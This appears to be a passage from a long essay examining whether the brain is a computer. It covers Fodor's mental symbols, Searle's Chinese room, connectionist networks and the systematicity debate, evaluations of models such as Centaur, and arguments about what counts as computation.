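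The symbol version is broader than the rule-program version because it doesn't require the rules to be stored anywhere. For example, Turing's machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately writes symbols on its tape, but its rules are built into the machine, not written on the tape.

In a 1977 review of Fodor's book, Dennett described a designer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Opponents could use this description to predict that they would be able to chase the queen around the board, but no line of the program encoded such a belief. Dennett took this as evidence against Fodor. Fodor answered that a system must explicitly represent only what it consults. The chess program consults a representation of the board, but never a rule about queens.

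Some rules have to be built in, because a machine that looked up every rule would need another rule for applying the one it found, then another for applying that, and so on without end. So the symbol version could be true even if the brain stored no if-then rules. It would be a much bigger problem for Fodor if the brain had no structured representations.

### Why think there are mental symbols?

One argument that thinking is the manipulation of symbols starts from what Fodor called the productivity of thought, the ability to think an unlimited number of new thoughts. Suppose a person has mental words for 1,000 things, 200 qualities and 100 actions. These can be combined into 4 trillion thoughts like "the angry dog chased the young postman". Someone who learned one of these thoughts every second would need more than 120,000 years to learn them all, but someone who has the 1,300 words and a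 way of combining them can think any of them immediately.

Critics object that there is no infinite ability to explain, because nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts, but the example needs only a large finite number. A better objection is that productivity supports the claim that mental representations have parts, but does not by itself show that the mind computes. The same objection applies to Fodor and Pylyshyn's related argument that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

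Fodor used computation to explain how meaning can make a difference in a physical brain. A nerve cell responds to chemicals and voltages, not to whether a thought is true, yet people mostly move from true thoughts to other true thoughts. Suppose a clerk who reads no English has one instruction, which is to write "N is a Y" when given slips of the form "All Xs are Ys" and "N is an X". From "All whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale", the clerk writes "Moby Dick is a mammal". The clerk only matches shapes, but if the first two slips are true, the third must be true. A machine can do the same, so a purely physical process can handle symbols in a way that fits their meanings. Fodor thought this showed how a physical thing could be rational.

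Some philosophers worry that, on this explanation, the shapes seem to do everything and the meanings nothing. Defenders of a different view of computing hold that meaning can influence what a machine does even though the machine doesn't represent it, just as a baseball's momentum helps to break a window although the window doesn't represent momentum. A more important limit for psychology is that the clerk's method guarantees a true conclusion only in deduction. Wet pavements make rain likely, but somebody may have been washing the street, and people have to weigh possibilities like that all the time.

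### Gallistel and King's read-write memory

In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), the psychologist C. R. Gallistel and the mathematician Adam King argued that brains use symbols, drawing mostly on the behaviour of animals. Desert ants wander in search of food and then run almost straight home. An ant that has walked 3 metres east and then 4 metres north is 5 metres from its nest. To head back, it has to keep a running total of how far it has gone in each direction. In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues tested how the ants measure distance by changing the length of their legs after they had walked 10 metres to some food. On the way back, ants on stilts, which took longer strides, went about 15 metres before searching for the nest, while ants with shortened legs went less than 6 metres. The ants seem to have stored something like a number of strides.

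Gallistel and King argued that a device can combine two quantities only if it has both at the same place and time. If an animal learned one of them earlier, its brain needs a memory that it can write the value into and later read it from. They added that the brain can't have a built-in answer for every possible journey, because there are far too many. Most neuroscientists think that memories are stored in the strengths of connections between nerve cells. Gallistel and King objected that a connection's strength is a poor record of a quantity, since a few well-timed experiences and many badly timed ones might leave it equally strong. They thought the values might be stored in molecules inside the cells.

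Experiments have produced evidence for both places. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues taught rats to fear the stimulation of a nerve pathway by pairing it with a shock. When they weakened the connections the fear went away, and when they strengthened them again it came back. In 2015 Tomás Ryan and colleagues gave mice a drug just after they had learned to fear a place. The drug prevented the connections between the relevant cells from strengthening, and the mice later showed no fear there. But they froze when the researchers switched on those cells with light, so some of the memory had survived. Ryan's group suggested that it lay in which cells were connected to which. Fredrik Johansson and colleagues found in 2014 that a single cell in a ferret's cerebellum could learn to pause after a particular delay of a fraction of a second, which is hard to explain by stronger or weaker connections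 alone.

A brain could also hold a running total in the continuing activity of its cells, with no separate store. In 2022 Ioannis Pisokas and colleagues cooled ants on their way home until they stopped moving. After warming up, the ants set off in the right direction but did not go far enough. This suggests that something more lasting than activity holds at least part of the total.

So far nobody has shown a nerve cell writing a learned value into a molecule and reading it back. The ants' behaviour is good evidence that brains store quantities and calculate with them. It is weaker evidence for symbols in Fodor's sense, because a magnitude such as a chemical's concentration could record a distance, just as a position on a slide rule does. Gallistel and King did not claim their evidence showed that people's beliefs are sentences.

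### Searle's three questions

Anyone who accepts that the mind uses symbols still has to explain how those symbols get their meanings. Searle's objections concern this problem, and he distinguished three questions that people often treat as one.

| Question | Name for the answer "yes" | Searle's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mind a computer program? | Strong AI | No |
| Can a computer simulate the brain's operations? | Weak AI | Yes |
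| Is the brain a digital computer? | Cognitivism | There is no fact about the brain that could make it one |

Searle thought the answer to the second question was obviously yes. A computer can simulate anything we can describe precisely enough as a series of steps, including the weather and the New York stock market. This assumes that the brain can be described this way, which few people on either side deny. His answer to the third question rests on a separate argument, that even a wall could count as running a program. The Chinese room is about the first question.

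### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in pieces of paper with Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he follows the instructions, which tell him which symbols to send back. The people outside are asking questions, and his answers are so good that they think there is a Chinese speaker in the room. Searle was responding to claims that programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood short stories. In Scientific American (1990), he set out the argument in steps:

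1. Computer programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols by their shapes.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about a hamburger is about a hamburger.
3. Handling symbols by their shapes is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and hardly anyone disputes the second. Searle uses the room to support the third. He does everything the program requires but doesn't know the Chinese word for hamburger, so a computer that does no more than he does can't know it either.

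The most common answer is the systems reply. On this view, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions, the boxes of symbols and his notes, and the system as a whole might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything, do the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't know what the symbols meant.

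Searle's critics don't accept that he would be the whole system. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), compared the case to Jekyll and Hyde, two characters who take turns using one body. Hyde's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that Jekyll is ignorant of it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, David Cole considered what would happen if the people outside asked questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle, so if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than him.

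The physicist Roger Penrose found it implausible that following instructions could create a second understanding that the person following them knows nothing about. It does sound odd, but intuition is a poor guide to what a system this large would or wouldn't understand. A small modern language model contains about 7 billion numbers and does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each to produce a word. Someone working by hand at one calculation per second would take more than 400 years per word. The systems reply therefore shows that the room doesn't prove the third premise, since understanding might belong to something other than the man, but it gives no reason to think that the system does understand.

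According to the robot reply to Searle's Chinese room argument, people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, cooked or eaten one, or heard about them from people who have. A computer could therefore come to understand if it were put inside a robot with cameras, microphones and arms, and learned as a child does. Searle answered that a camera would only send more symbols into the room. He could sit inside the robot and turn strings of numbers into other strings without ever knowing that the first came from a camera and the second moved an arm. He added that anyone who gives the robot reply has already accepted that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding.

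Searle is right about the concession, but the founders of the symbol version could easily make it. On Newell and Simon's definition, a symbol designates hamburgers only if it lets the system affect hamburgers or respond to them. A room that exchanges only slips of paper can do little of either. Vera and Simon held that perception and movement give a system's symbols their meaning. Searle could still object that being connected to hamburgers is different from understanding what they are.

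### How symbols connect to the world

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who thought Searle had defeated the systems reply, named the difficulty the symbol grounding problem. A person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese would look up one string of symbols and find only more symbols to look up. Someone who already spoke another language might eventually decipher them, but someone learning Chinese as a first language could not even start.

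Harnad proposed that a few symbols get their meanings directly, by being connected to an ability to recognise things with the senses, and that the rest get theirs by combining these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise the first zebra they meet. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn to sort the sensory input, and that a symbol system could then work with the names of the categories.

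The proposal works best for things people can point to. Vera and Simon noted how indirect the connection between symbol and world is for an idea like China, and it is even harder to say what sensory ability would ground "perhaps" or "justice". But scientists can investigate whether a system's symbols have the right connections to the world, whereas there is no agreed test for the understanding Searle has in mind.

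### What the Chinese room leaves standing

The fourth step of Searle's argument is that running a program is not enough for a mind. Minds might still compute, just as bread contains flour even though flour alone is not enough to make it. Searle acknowledged this in 1990, when he wrote that someone who accepts the Chinese room argument could still think mental processes are computations on sentences in the head. How the sentences get their meanings would be a separate question from how the brain processes them.

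Fodor thought, roughly, that thinking is computation on sentences in Mentalese and that connections to the world give those sentences their meanings. The second view is a version of the robot reply to Searle's Chinese room argument. Fodor could accept every step of that argument and keep his theory.

The Chinese room doesn't refute the physical symbol system hypothesis. Newell and Simon claimed that symbol systems can act intelligently, and Searle supposes that the room gives excellent answers. His argument does count against the software version if that version means that a program is all there is to a mind. Searle also concluded that a machine can think only if it has causal powers equal to the brain's, but he did not say what those powers are, so it is hard to tell which machines would lack them.

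### Context and novelty

Kelty-Stephen and Mangalam object instead to the idea that each symbol carries its own meaning. In the collection by Kelty-Stephen and colleagues, they argue that computing depends on such symbols. For example, 1 + 1 makes 2 whether or not it is raining, and any machine with the same symbols and rules gets the same result. They conclude that a computer must cope badly with changes of context and anything new, whereas brains cope well with both. They also claim that the rules and symbols of a computing mind would have to be innate, because both are arbitrary and experience could not teach them.

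This is an objection to Fodor's account of thinking as symbol manipulation. Kelty-Stephen and Mangalam take from him the idea that computing means applying rules locally to symbols with local meanings, as well as much of what they say about innate knowledge.

A fixed symbol can still have different effects in different contexts because a system can respond to several symbols at once. A program can treat "bank" as the edge of a river if "fishing" is in memory and as a business if "loan" is. The hard part is finding out which of many other facts matter, and this is the frame problem again. Fodor agreed that this was serious, because whether a new belief simplifies your overall picture of the world depends on everything else you believe, not on the form of the mental sentence that expresses it. iCog reports that he thought the mind is a computer only in peripheral processes, such as early vision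 and fine control of movement, and not in the way people revise their beliefs. The objection from context is therefore strong against the claim that all thought is symbol manipulation, but Fodor never made that claim.

The objection from novelty is weaker. The productivity argument explains new combinations of old symbols. New basic symbols are harder to explain, but Newell and Simon's systems can create expressions freely and let a symbol stand for any of them. The difficulty is choosing useful categories. Every emerald seen so far is green, but every one also fits the description "green until 2050 and blue afterwards", and a learner has to prefer the first description. Any system that learns, including a brain, has to make this choice whether or not it uses symbols, so the difficulty is not specific to computers, although Kelty-Stephen and Mangalam count it against them.

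Kelty-Stephen and Mangalam's claim about arbitrary symbols is mistaken. Children learn that the sound "dog" stands for dogs, although nothing about the sound resembles one. The genetic code shows that a system of arbitrary symbols can also evolve, which Kelty-Stephen and Mangalam doubt because no law of nature would guarantee it. The pairings in the code could have been different. In most human genes the three-letter sequence UGA marks the end of a protein, but in mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy, it stands for one of the protein's building blocks.

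Kelty-Stephen and Mangalam know that some models spread a meaning over many units, none of which stands for anything by itself, but they argue that such a system would no longer be a computer. That follows only if computing requires each symbol to have its own meaning, which the people who build these models do not accept.

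## Computation by networks of neurons

The network version of the computer metaphor holds that the brain computes through many simple units, and that what a person knows lies in how those units are connected. It needs neither a stored list of rules nor sentences in the head. The idea predates Newell and Simon's programs and goes back to Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a self-taught logician who was twenty when their paper appeared.

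### One or the other but not both

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described an idealised nerve cell by five assumptions:

- The cell fires completely or not at all.
- It fires if a fixed number of excitatory signals reach it at almost the same moment.
- The only delay that matters is at the synapses, the junctions between cells.
- A single inhibitory signal prevents the cell from firing at that moment.
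- The connections never change.

At any moment the statement "this cell is firing" is either true or false, so McCulloch and Pitts could describe a net of such cells in the language of logic. They drew small nets for "or", "and" and "and not", and showed how to combine them into larger ones.

Suppose a net has to detect when exactly one of two cells, A and B, is firing. It needs three more cells, each of which fires on a single excitatory signal. A excites C and inhibits D, while B excites D and inhibits C. Both C and D excite E, which gives the answer two steps after the input.

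| A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| fires | silent | fires | silent | fires |
| silent | fires | silent | fires | fires |
| fires | fires | silent | silent | silent |

This net does the same job as the exclusive-or gate in Block's adding machine. It gives the right answers because of how its cells are connected. No cell contains a rule about "one but not both" or reads instructions.

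McCulloch and Pitts also designed a net that reproduces an illusion. Something cold can feel hot if it touches the skin only for a moment, whereas a longer touch feels cold. In their net, the "heat" cell fires if the skin's cold receptor was active three steps ago and silent two steps ago. The "cold" cell fires only if the receptor was active on two steps in a row, so a very short touch sets off only the "heat" cell. But McCulloch and Pitts pointed out that different nets would produce the same illusion. So even if a net responds as people do, the brain may produce the response differently.

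### Learning from examples

McCulloch and Pitts assumed that connections never change, which leaves out learning. They replaced nets that learn with "fictitious" unchanging nets that would behave identically, but warned that this was a mathematical convenience and not an explanation of learning.

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a machine that learns from its mistakes. In its simplest form it is one unit with several inputs, each with a connection strength called a weight. The unit adds up the weights of the active inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The weights of the active inputs go up when the unit should have fired and didn't, and go down when it fired and shouldn't have. Rosenblatt's group built a version with 400 light sensors and electric motors that turned dials to change the weights.

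A unit with two inputs, A and B, can learn to compute "A or B". Both weights start at 0, the threshold is 1, and weights change by 1 at a time. When only A is on, the total is 0, so the unit wrongly stays silent and A's weight goes up to 1. The same happens when only B is on. The unit then gets every case right.

The unit cannot learn "one or the other but not both". The first two corrections are the same as before, but when A and B appear together the total is 2 and the unit wrongly fires. Both weights go down to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. No other weights would work either. The unit has to stay silent when nothing is active, so the threshold must be above zero. Each input alone has to reach the threshold, so the two together must exceed it, and the unit fires when it should not.

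Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interest and funding fell after researchers found major flaws in the early networks, and then revived in the 1980s.

The 1943 net could solve the problem because it had units C and D between the inputs and the output, E. Researchers already knew that such hidden units would help, but they did not know how to train them, because a teacher could specify the correct output for E but not for C and D.

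When a unit's correct output is known, a simple rule changes each weight by a small constant × (target − output) × input. If the constant is 0.1, the target 1, the output 0.6 and the input 0.5, the weight rises by 0.02. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986, extends this rule to hidden units by working back from the output error to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to it. The method needs units with graded outputs, because a small change to the weights of an all-or-nothing unit usually leaves its output the same and so gives no indication of which way to adjust them.

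### Replacing the computer with the brain

The researchers who revived networks called themselves connectionists. In *The Architecture of Mind*, Rumelhart described their goal as "to replace the computer metaphor with the brain metaphor". A sceptical student had once asked Rumelhart whether his theories would be different if computers had happened to do many things at once, and he admitted that they might be.

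Rumelhart thought the argument that hardware doesn't matter was misleading. It holds for ordinary computers because they share the same general design, but a machine of a different design makes different algorithms easy. Since nerve cells are slow and numerous, he expected the brain to use methods in which many cells work together over few steps, such as finding the best match to a large number of clues. An ordinary computer keeps its knowledge in memory for a processor to consult, whereas a network's knowledge is in its connections and directly shapes what it does.

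He still called this "brain-style computation", so he was changing the kind of computer in the metaphor more than abandoning it. He also simulated his networks on ordinary computers.

In 1986 Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tenses of English verbs, without giving it a rule about adding *-ed*. It began with ten common verbs, mostly irregular, and later went through a stage of making mistakes like "comed", as children do. In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out that the mistakes appeared just after the modellers added hundreds of mostly regular verbs to its training. Children hear no such sudden increase in regular verbs, so their mistakes must have a different cause.

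### The systematicity argument

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that networks could not be the right theory of thinking. They compared knowing a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. Someone with only the phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's. Native speakers are never like that, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the same was true of thought. Their argument runs as follows:

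1. The ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
2. This is not an accident, so a theory of the mind's basic design should explain it.
3. If thoughts are built from parts, the explanation is easy, because both thoughts use the same parts and the same way of combining them.
4. Nothing in the basic design of a network requires its states to have such parts, so a network could represent one thought and not the other.
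5. So the mind is not a network at the level of thoughts, though it may be a symbol system that a network of nerve cells carries out.

The argument doesn't apply to vocabulary, since a person can know the word "cat" and not "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn expected to find the same pattern in animals. If an animal could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle, they expected that it could also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

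A network could have one unit for John-as-lover and another for the-girl-as-loved, but these units would give it no way to represent John as loved.

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, accepted that thought is systematic and designed a network that would be systematic too. He represented each person and each role by a pattern of numbers, and multiplied each person's pattern by the pattern for that person's role. Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved is (1, −1). Multiplying each number for John by each number for the lover gives 1, 1, 2, 2. Doing the same for the girl as loved gives 3, −3, 1, −1. Adding the two results gives 4, −2, 3, 1, four numbers that represent "John loves the girl" and that four units can hold.

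None of the four units stands for John or the girl, but the network can recover both. To find the lover, it adds the numbers in each pair and halves the results, which gives (1, 2), the values for John. Subtracting instead of adding gives (3, 1), the values for the girl. The same method represents "the girl loves John" as 4, 2, 3, −1, so a network that can represent one thought can represent the other.

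Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that Smolensky's scheme was not enough, because a network could equally well be built without it. But symbols alone don't guarantee systematic thought either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Ken Aizawa's example of a Turing machine whose alphabet includes "John", "loves" and "Mary". Its table could let it write "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John". Someone who prefers the symbolic explanation has to argue that such a machine would need an extra, unnatural restriction to have this gap, whereas a network would need an extra device to avoid it. That is a reasonable argument for the symbolic theory, but it doesn't prove that networks cannot explain thought.

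### A network that learns made-up words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested people and a network on the same task. Twenty-five people saw 14 instructions in an invented language, each paired with a row of coloured circles that showed its meaning, and were then asked to work out the meanings of 10 new instructions. If "dax" means a red circle, "dax blicket" means three red circles and "kiki" means a blue circle, then "kiki blicket" should mean three blue circles. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time.

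The network was trained on a long series of small invented languages, each with different rules and meanings. It then had to learn a new language from examples, without any change to its weights. It answered correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, it scored 77.8 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent for people. The best version made no mistakes when it always gave its most likely answer.

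The close match in scores is less impressive than it looks because Lake and Baroni deliberately included the kinds of mistakes people make in the network's training, at about the same rate. The stronger result is that an ordinary network, with no symbolic parts added, learned to combine new words.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) gave the most systematic version of this network 100 new instructions in the same kind of language, and tried each one with every pairing of words and colours. The network always succeeded on 51 instructions, sometimes on 24 and never on 25. On one instruction, it was right 62 per cent of the time when the word it had to use in a new way meant green, but only 16 per cent when the word meant yellow. Its training included only rules that produced between two and eight circles, and it failed when a word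 meant "repeat nine times", even when it could have copied the answer from the examples.

Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new instructions, and people also make mistakes. Still, it would be surprising if people found yellow so much harder than green. The tests show that this small network learned something narrower than the rules of the language.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that a perfect score would not have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that a network could behave systematically. If a language had only four sentences, "a sees b", "b sees a", "a sees a" and "b sees b", a speaker could have memorised them all. But if every speaker knew all four, memorisation would not explain why nobody knew only three.

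Larger networks have made it harder to argue from behaviour that minds compute with symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About 67 per cent of the sentences it generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training text. Later models write working programs, which requires following strict rules about how symbols combine. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that symbols are useful for describing the problems that minds solve, and that networks increasingly explain how minds solve them.

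Language models learn from text written by people, who already combine words systematically. Learning from systematic language could also be part of why people think systematically, since children learn from adults' speech. But if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that animals think systematically too, it can't explain how animals that learn no language do so.

### Do networks that match people work like people?

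Spaun, a model Eliasmith's group published in 2012, has about 2.5 million simulated neurons, arranged in groups that correspond to parts of the brain. It takes images of digits and other symbols as input and responds by writing with a simulated arm. It can do eight tasks without being rewired between them, such as copying handwriting, repeating a list, counting, and completing patterns like those in intelligence tests. When it repeats a list, it is most accurate on the first and last items, as people are.

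Spaun holds a list by combining each digit with its position, using a compressed form of Smolensky's tensor product. The compression and the noise in its simulated neurons cause its mistakes. Its simulated basal ganglia choose the next action by comparing the current situation with a set of conditions, much as a production system does. So the network applies something like rules to something like symbols, which is the role Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed for networks.

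Spaun's match with people is better evidence of how people do the tasks than a good score on one task would be, because a single mechanism has to produce both the successes and the errors across many tasks. However, Eliasmith's group calculated most of the connections in advance to perform chosen functions. Spaun therefore shows how nerve cells could do these tasks, but not how a brain acquires the ability to do them.

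Deep networks, which have many layers of units, are closer to learning from scratch. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared one with the visual cortex of two monkeys, recording from nearly 300 sites while the monkeys looked at 5,760 images. The network had learned to recognise objects in other pictures, without any data from brains. For each site, the researchers fitted a weighted mixture of the network's units to the site's responses to some of the images, then tested the mixture on the rest. The network's top layer accounted for about half of the predictable variation in the responses of the highest visual area. An intermediate layer did about as well for an area earlier in the pathway.

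This supports the idea that the cells respond as they do because such responses are useful for recognising objects. It is weaker evidence about how the monkey recognises objects, because a fitted mixture can predict a cell's response from features that merely tend to occur together. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time and a standard network about 22 per cent. After training on pictures with misleading textures, the same kind of network chose the shape about 81 per cent of the time, so the difference came largely from what the network had been trained on.

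People also learn differently from artificial networks. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* reports that, given fewer than ten examples, people learned new kinds of object faster than the strongest networks tested.

### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model, Centaur, could predict people's choices. They collected the choices of 60,092 people, trained Centaur on nine-tenths of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. On average, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57 per cent for psychologists' own models. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published scores.) Centaur also predicted choices in a familiar task that had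 been given a new story about magic carpets.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur did best. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four. It also beat them when the instructions told it always to choose the letter J, which it would have done if it were following the instructions. On two tasks, it beat them even when given only the list of previous choices. So Centaur can do well by exploiting patterns in the choices, such as people's tendency to repeat themselves, although it did best with the original text.

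Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person throughout an experiment. Suppose someone must choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and halfway through the better machine becomes the worse one. A model that always predicts that the person will repeat their last choice will be right most of the time, because people switch only occasionally. But if that model plays the game itself, it never switches. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play such a game and found that it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. In another task, people explore more when they have more choices ahead of them. Centaur did not show this pattern, although Binz and colleagues had found that its average score on the task was close to people's.

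Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol who has also criticised networks as models of vision, tested Centaur's memory. It could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. Bowers compares such a model to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analog one. Opening the digital clock will not explain how the analog clock's hands move.

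*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that on one task a general-purpose language model predicted people's choices almost as well as Centaur did. If quite different models fit the same data, the fit can't show which of them works as people do. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) go further, seeing Centaur as leading to a model of behaviour "sans cognition". Their group includes Lebiere and Stocco, who work on the rival Common Model.

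Centaur can still help psychologists find explanations. Binz's group looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple, readable model predicted badly, and used them to improve the readable model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The explanation came from the readable model, and Centaur's accuracy served as a measure of how much there was to explain.

### Neither digital nor analog

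The connectionists described the brain as a different kind of computer but did not settle what kind. Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, argue that the brain's computing is neither digital nor analog. In their view, digital computing needs strings of digits, and analog computing needs signals that vary continuously. A nerve cell typically sends separate impulses, or spikes, so its signal isn't continuous, but the rate of spikes can rise or fall by degrees, so the signal isn't a string of digits either.

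Removing a digit from the number 110 changes it to 11 or 10, whereas removing one spike from a cell that fires 40 times a second usually changes the cell's message very little. Piccinini and Bahar still hold that the brain computes, in a general sense that covers many ways of processing signals. But they conclude that the brain's computing needs its own mathematical theory, and that psychologists should replace or reinterpret theories of thinking based on other kinds of computing. In a later post on The Brains Blog, *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation*, Piccinini wrote that he was not aware of any refutation.

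The disagreement with Maley is partly about the meaning of "analog computing". His definition allows quantities that change in steps, so it covers neurons that represent something by their firing rate, even though their spikes are discrete events.

Piccinini and Bahar's view is a more serious problem for the symbol version but doesn't refute it. A chip is digital only because its circuits treat varying voltages as either high or low, and groups of nerve cells might likewise sort their activity into distinct symbols. A defender of mental symbols would have to show that nerve cells do this.

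### Nerve cells are not switches

Modern networks have dropped the assumption that a unit either fires or doesn't, but most still treat it as a simple device that adds up its inputs. The branches of real nerve cells, called dendrites, do much more. In 2020 Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues recorded from cells in human brain tissue that surgeons had removed. They found electrical pulses in the dendrites that were strongest when the input was just large enough to trigger them, and weaker when it was larger. In a computer model, these pulses allowed one cell to detect when either of two inputs was active but not both, which a single perceptron cannot do.

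In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cell from a rat's cortex. They needed a network with five to eight layers to predict the cell's spikes to the nearest millisecond. If one cell computes as much as a network, Miłkowski is right that the brain's building blocks may perform more than primitive operations.

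McCulloch and Pitts anticipated part of this objection. They proved, for example, that nets in which an inhibitory signal blocks a cell completely and nets in which it only raises the cell's threshold can imitate each other, though perhaps more slowly. A defender can likewise treat each branch of a cell as a unit and still claim that the brain computes through many simple parts. But the defender can no longer assume that a model with one simple unit per nerve cell has copied the brain's mechanism, even though such a model can make good predictions, as the fruit fly simulation did.

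It is also unclear whether the brain could learn by backpropagation, which changes each connection using information about errors made elsewhere in the network. A synapse seems to have access mainly to the activity of the two cells it joins and to chemicals in the surrounding tissue. Neuroscientists have proposed several ways a brain could do something similar, but nobody has yet shown that the cortex learns in any of these ways.

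### Weights and activity

Brette's objection that only the modeller separates fixed weights from changing activity also applies to claims about what networks can compute. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts showed that someone can connect a net to compute any suitable statement in logic. Many people take this as support for the idea that the brain is a computer, but Brette points out that the person who chooses the connections is outside the net. A pile of transistors could also compute almost anything if somebody wired it up, but nobody calls the pile a computer.

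Brette is right that we learn little about what a particular brain does from the power of model networks, but the modeller's decision to hold the weights fixed is not always arbitrary. Activity changes within milliseconds, while many connections keep roughly the same strength for hours or longer. Someone modelling how a person recognises a face in half a second can reasonably treat most connections as fixed, just as someone forecasting tomorrow's weather can treat the mountains as fixed. The approximation is poor for connections that change within seconds, and it fails for a model of learning.

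Artificial networks can also store what they learn in their activity, not only in their weights. In Lake and Baroni's test, the weights were fixed, yet the network learned the meanings of new words from the examples and held those meanings only in its activity.

For the network version of the computer metaphor, it is enough that a brain's connections determine, at any given time, which responses follow from which signals. The division between weights and activity doesn't have to be permanent. But then the claim that the brain computes depends less on networks and more on what it means for any physical thing to turn inputs into outputs.

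## The brain as a device that computes functions

A sound from your right reaches your right ear slightly before your left. If your ears are 20 centimetres apart and the sound comes from 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead, it travels about 10 centimetres further to the left ear, which takes 0.29 milliseconds. For sounds from in front, each delay corresponds to one direction, so there is a function from delays to directions. People can tell roughly where a sound comes from, and neuroscientists often say that the brain computes the direction.

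The input-output version of the computer metaphor generalises from cases like this. It holds that the brain computes functions, meaning that it maps inputs to outputs, whatever the internal mechanism. That mechanism could be if-then rules, sentences in the head, networks of simple units, or something nobody has thought of yet. Someone who holds this version can therefore accept most of the objections to rules, software and symbols.

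In *Brains as Computers*, Brette asks what saying that the brain "computes" a sound's direction adds to the fact that people can hear where a sound comes from. It could mean that the brain arrives at the direction by a series of elementary steps, or that some activity in the brain represents the direction. Either claim would need evidence, and whether the brain computes functions depends on whether computing requires such steps or representations.

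### A test that almost nothing fails

In the weakest sense, a system computes a function if some algorithm would give the same outputs for the same inputs. The brain almost certainly does this. Suppose a listener can tell apart 100 delays. A table with 100 rows can list the listener's response to each, and looking up a row is an algorithm. In principle, a table could cover a whole life, with a row for every series of signals that the senses can tell apart, though nobody could write it down.

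The best-known argument that people can do something no algorithm can do starts from a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. If a program can do a fair amount of arithmetic and never contradicts itself, there is some true statement about numbers that it cannot prove. The philosopher John Lucas, and later Penrose, argued that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, and so cannot be such a program. Miłkowski answers in *Objections to Computationalism* that the argument works only if mathematicians know for certain that their own thinking is free of contradictions, and people contradict themselves without noticing.

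If the brain is a computer because an algorithm can calculate its outputs from its inputs, then so is nearly everything else. A ball thrown at a given speed and angle lands at a certain distance, and an algorithm can calculate that distance. The US Army paid for ENIAC largely to calculate how far artillery shells would go. The army also fired real shells and measured how far they went, but people don't consider those shells computers.

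### Four stricter definitions

In 2022 the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap pointed out that "physical machinery that carries out an algorithm" is too broad a definition of a computer, because it would include a thrown ball. Computer scientists call DNA and quantum devices computers, though they work nothing like a laptop, because they could in principle do any computation. Following this usage, Richards and Lillicrap define a computer as physical machinery that can, in theory, compute any computable function, which a thrown ball cannot do. Brette's test, as before, is whether someone can program the machinery.

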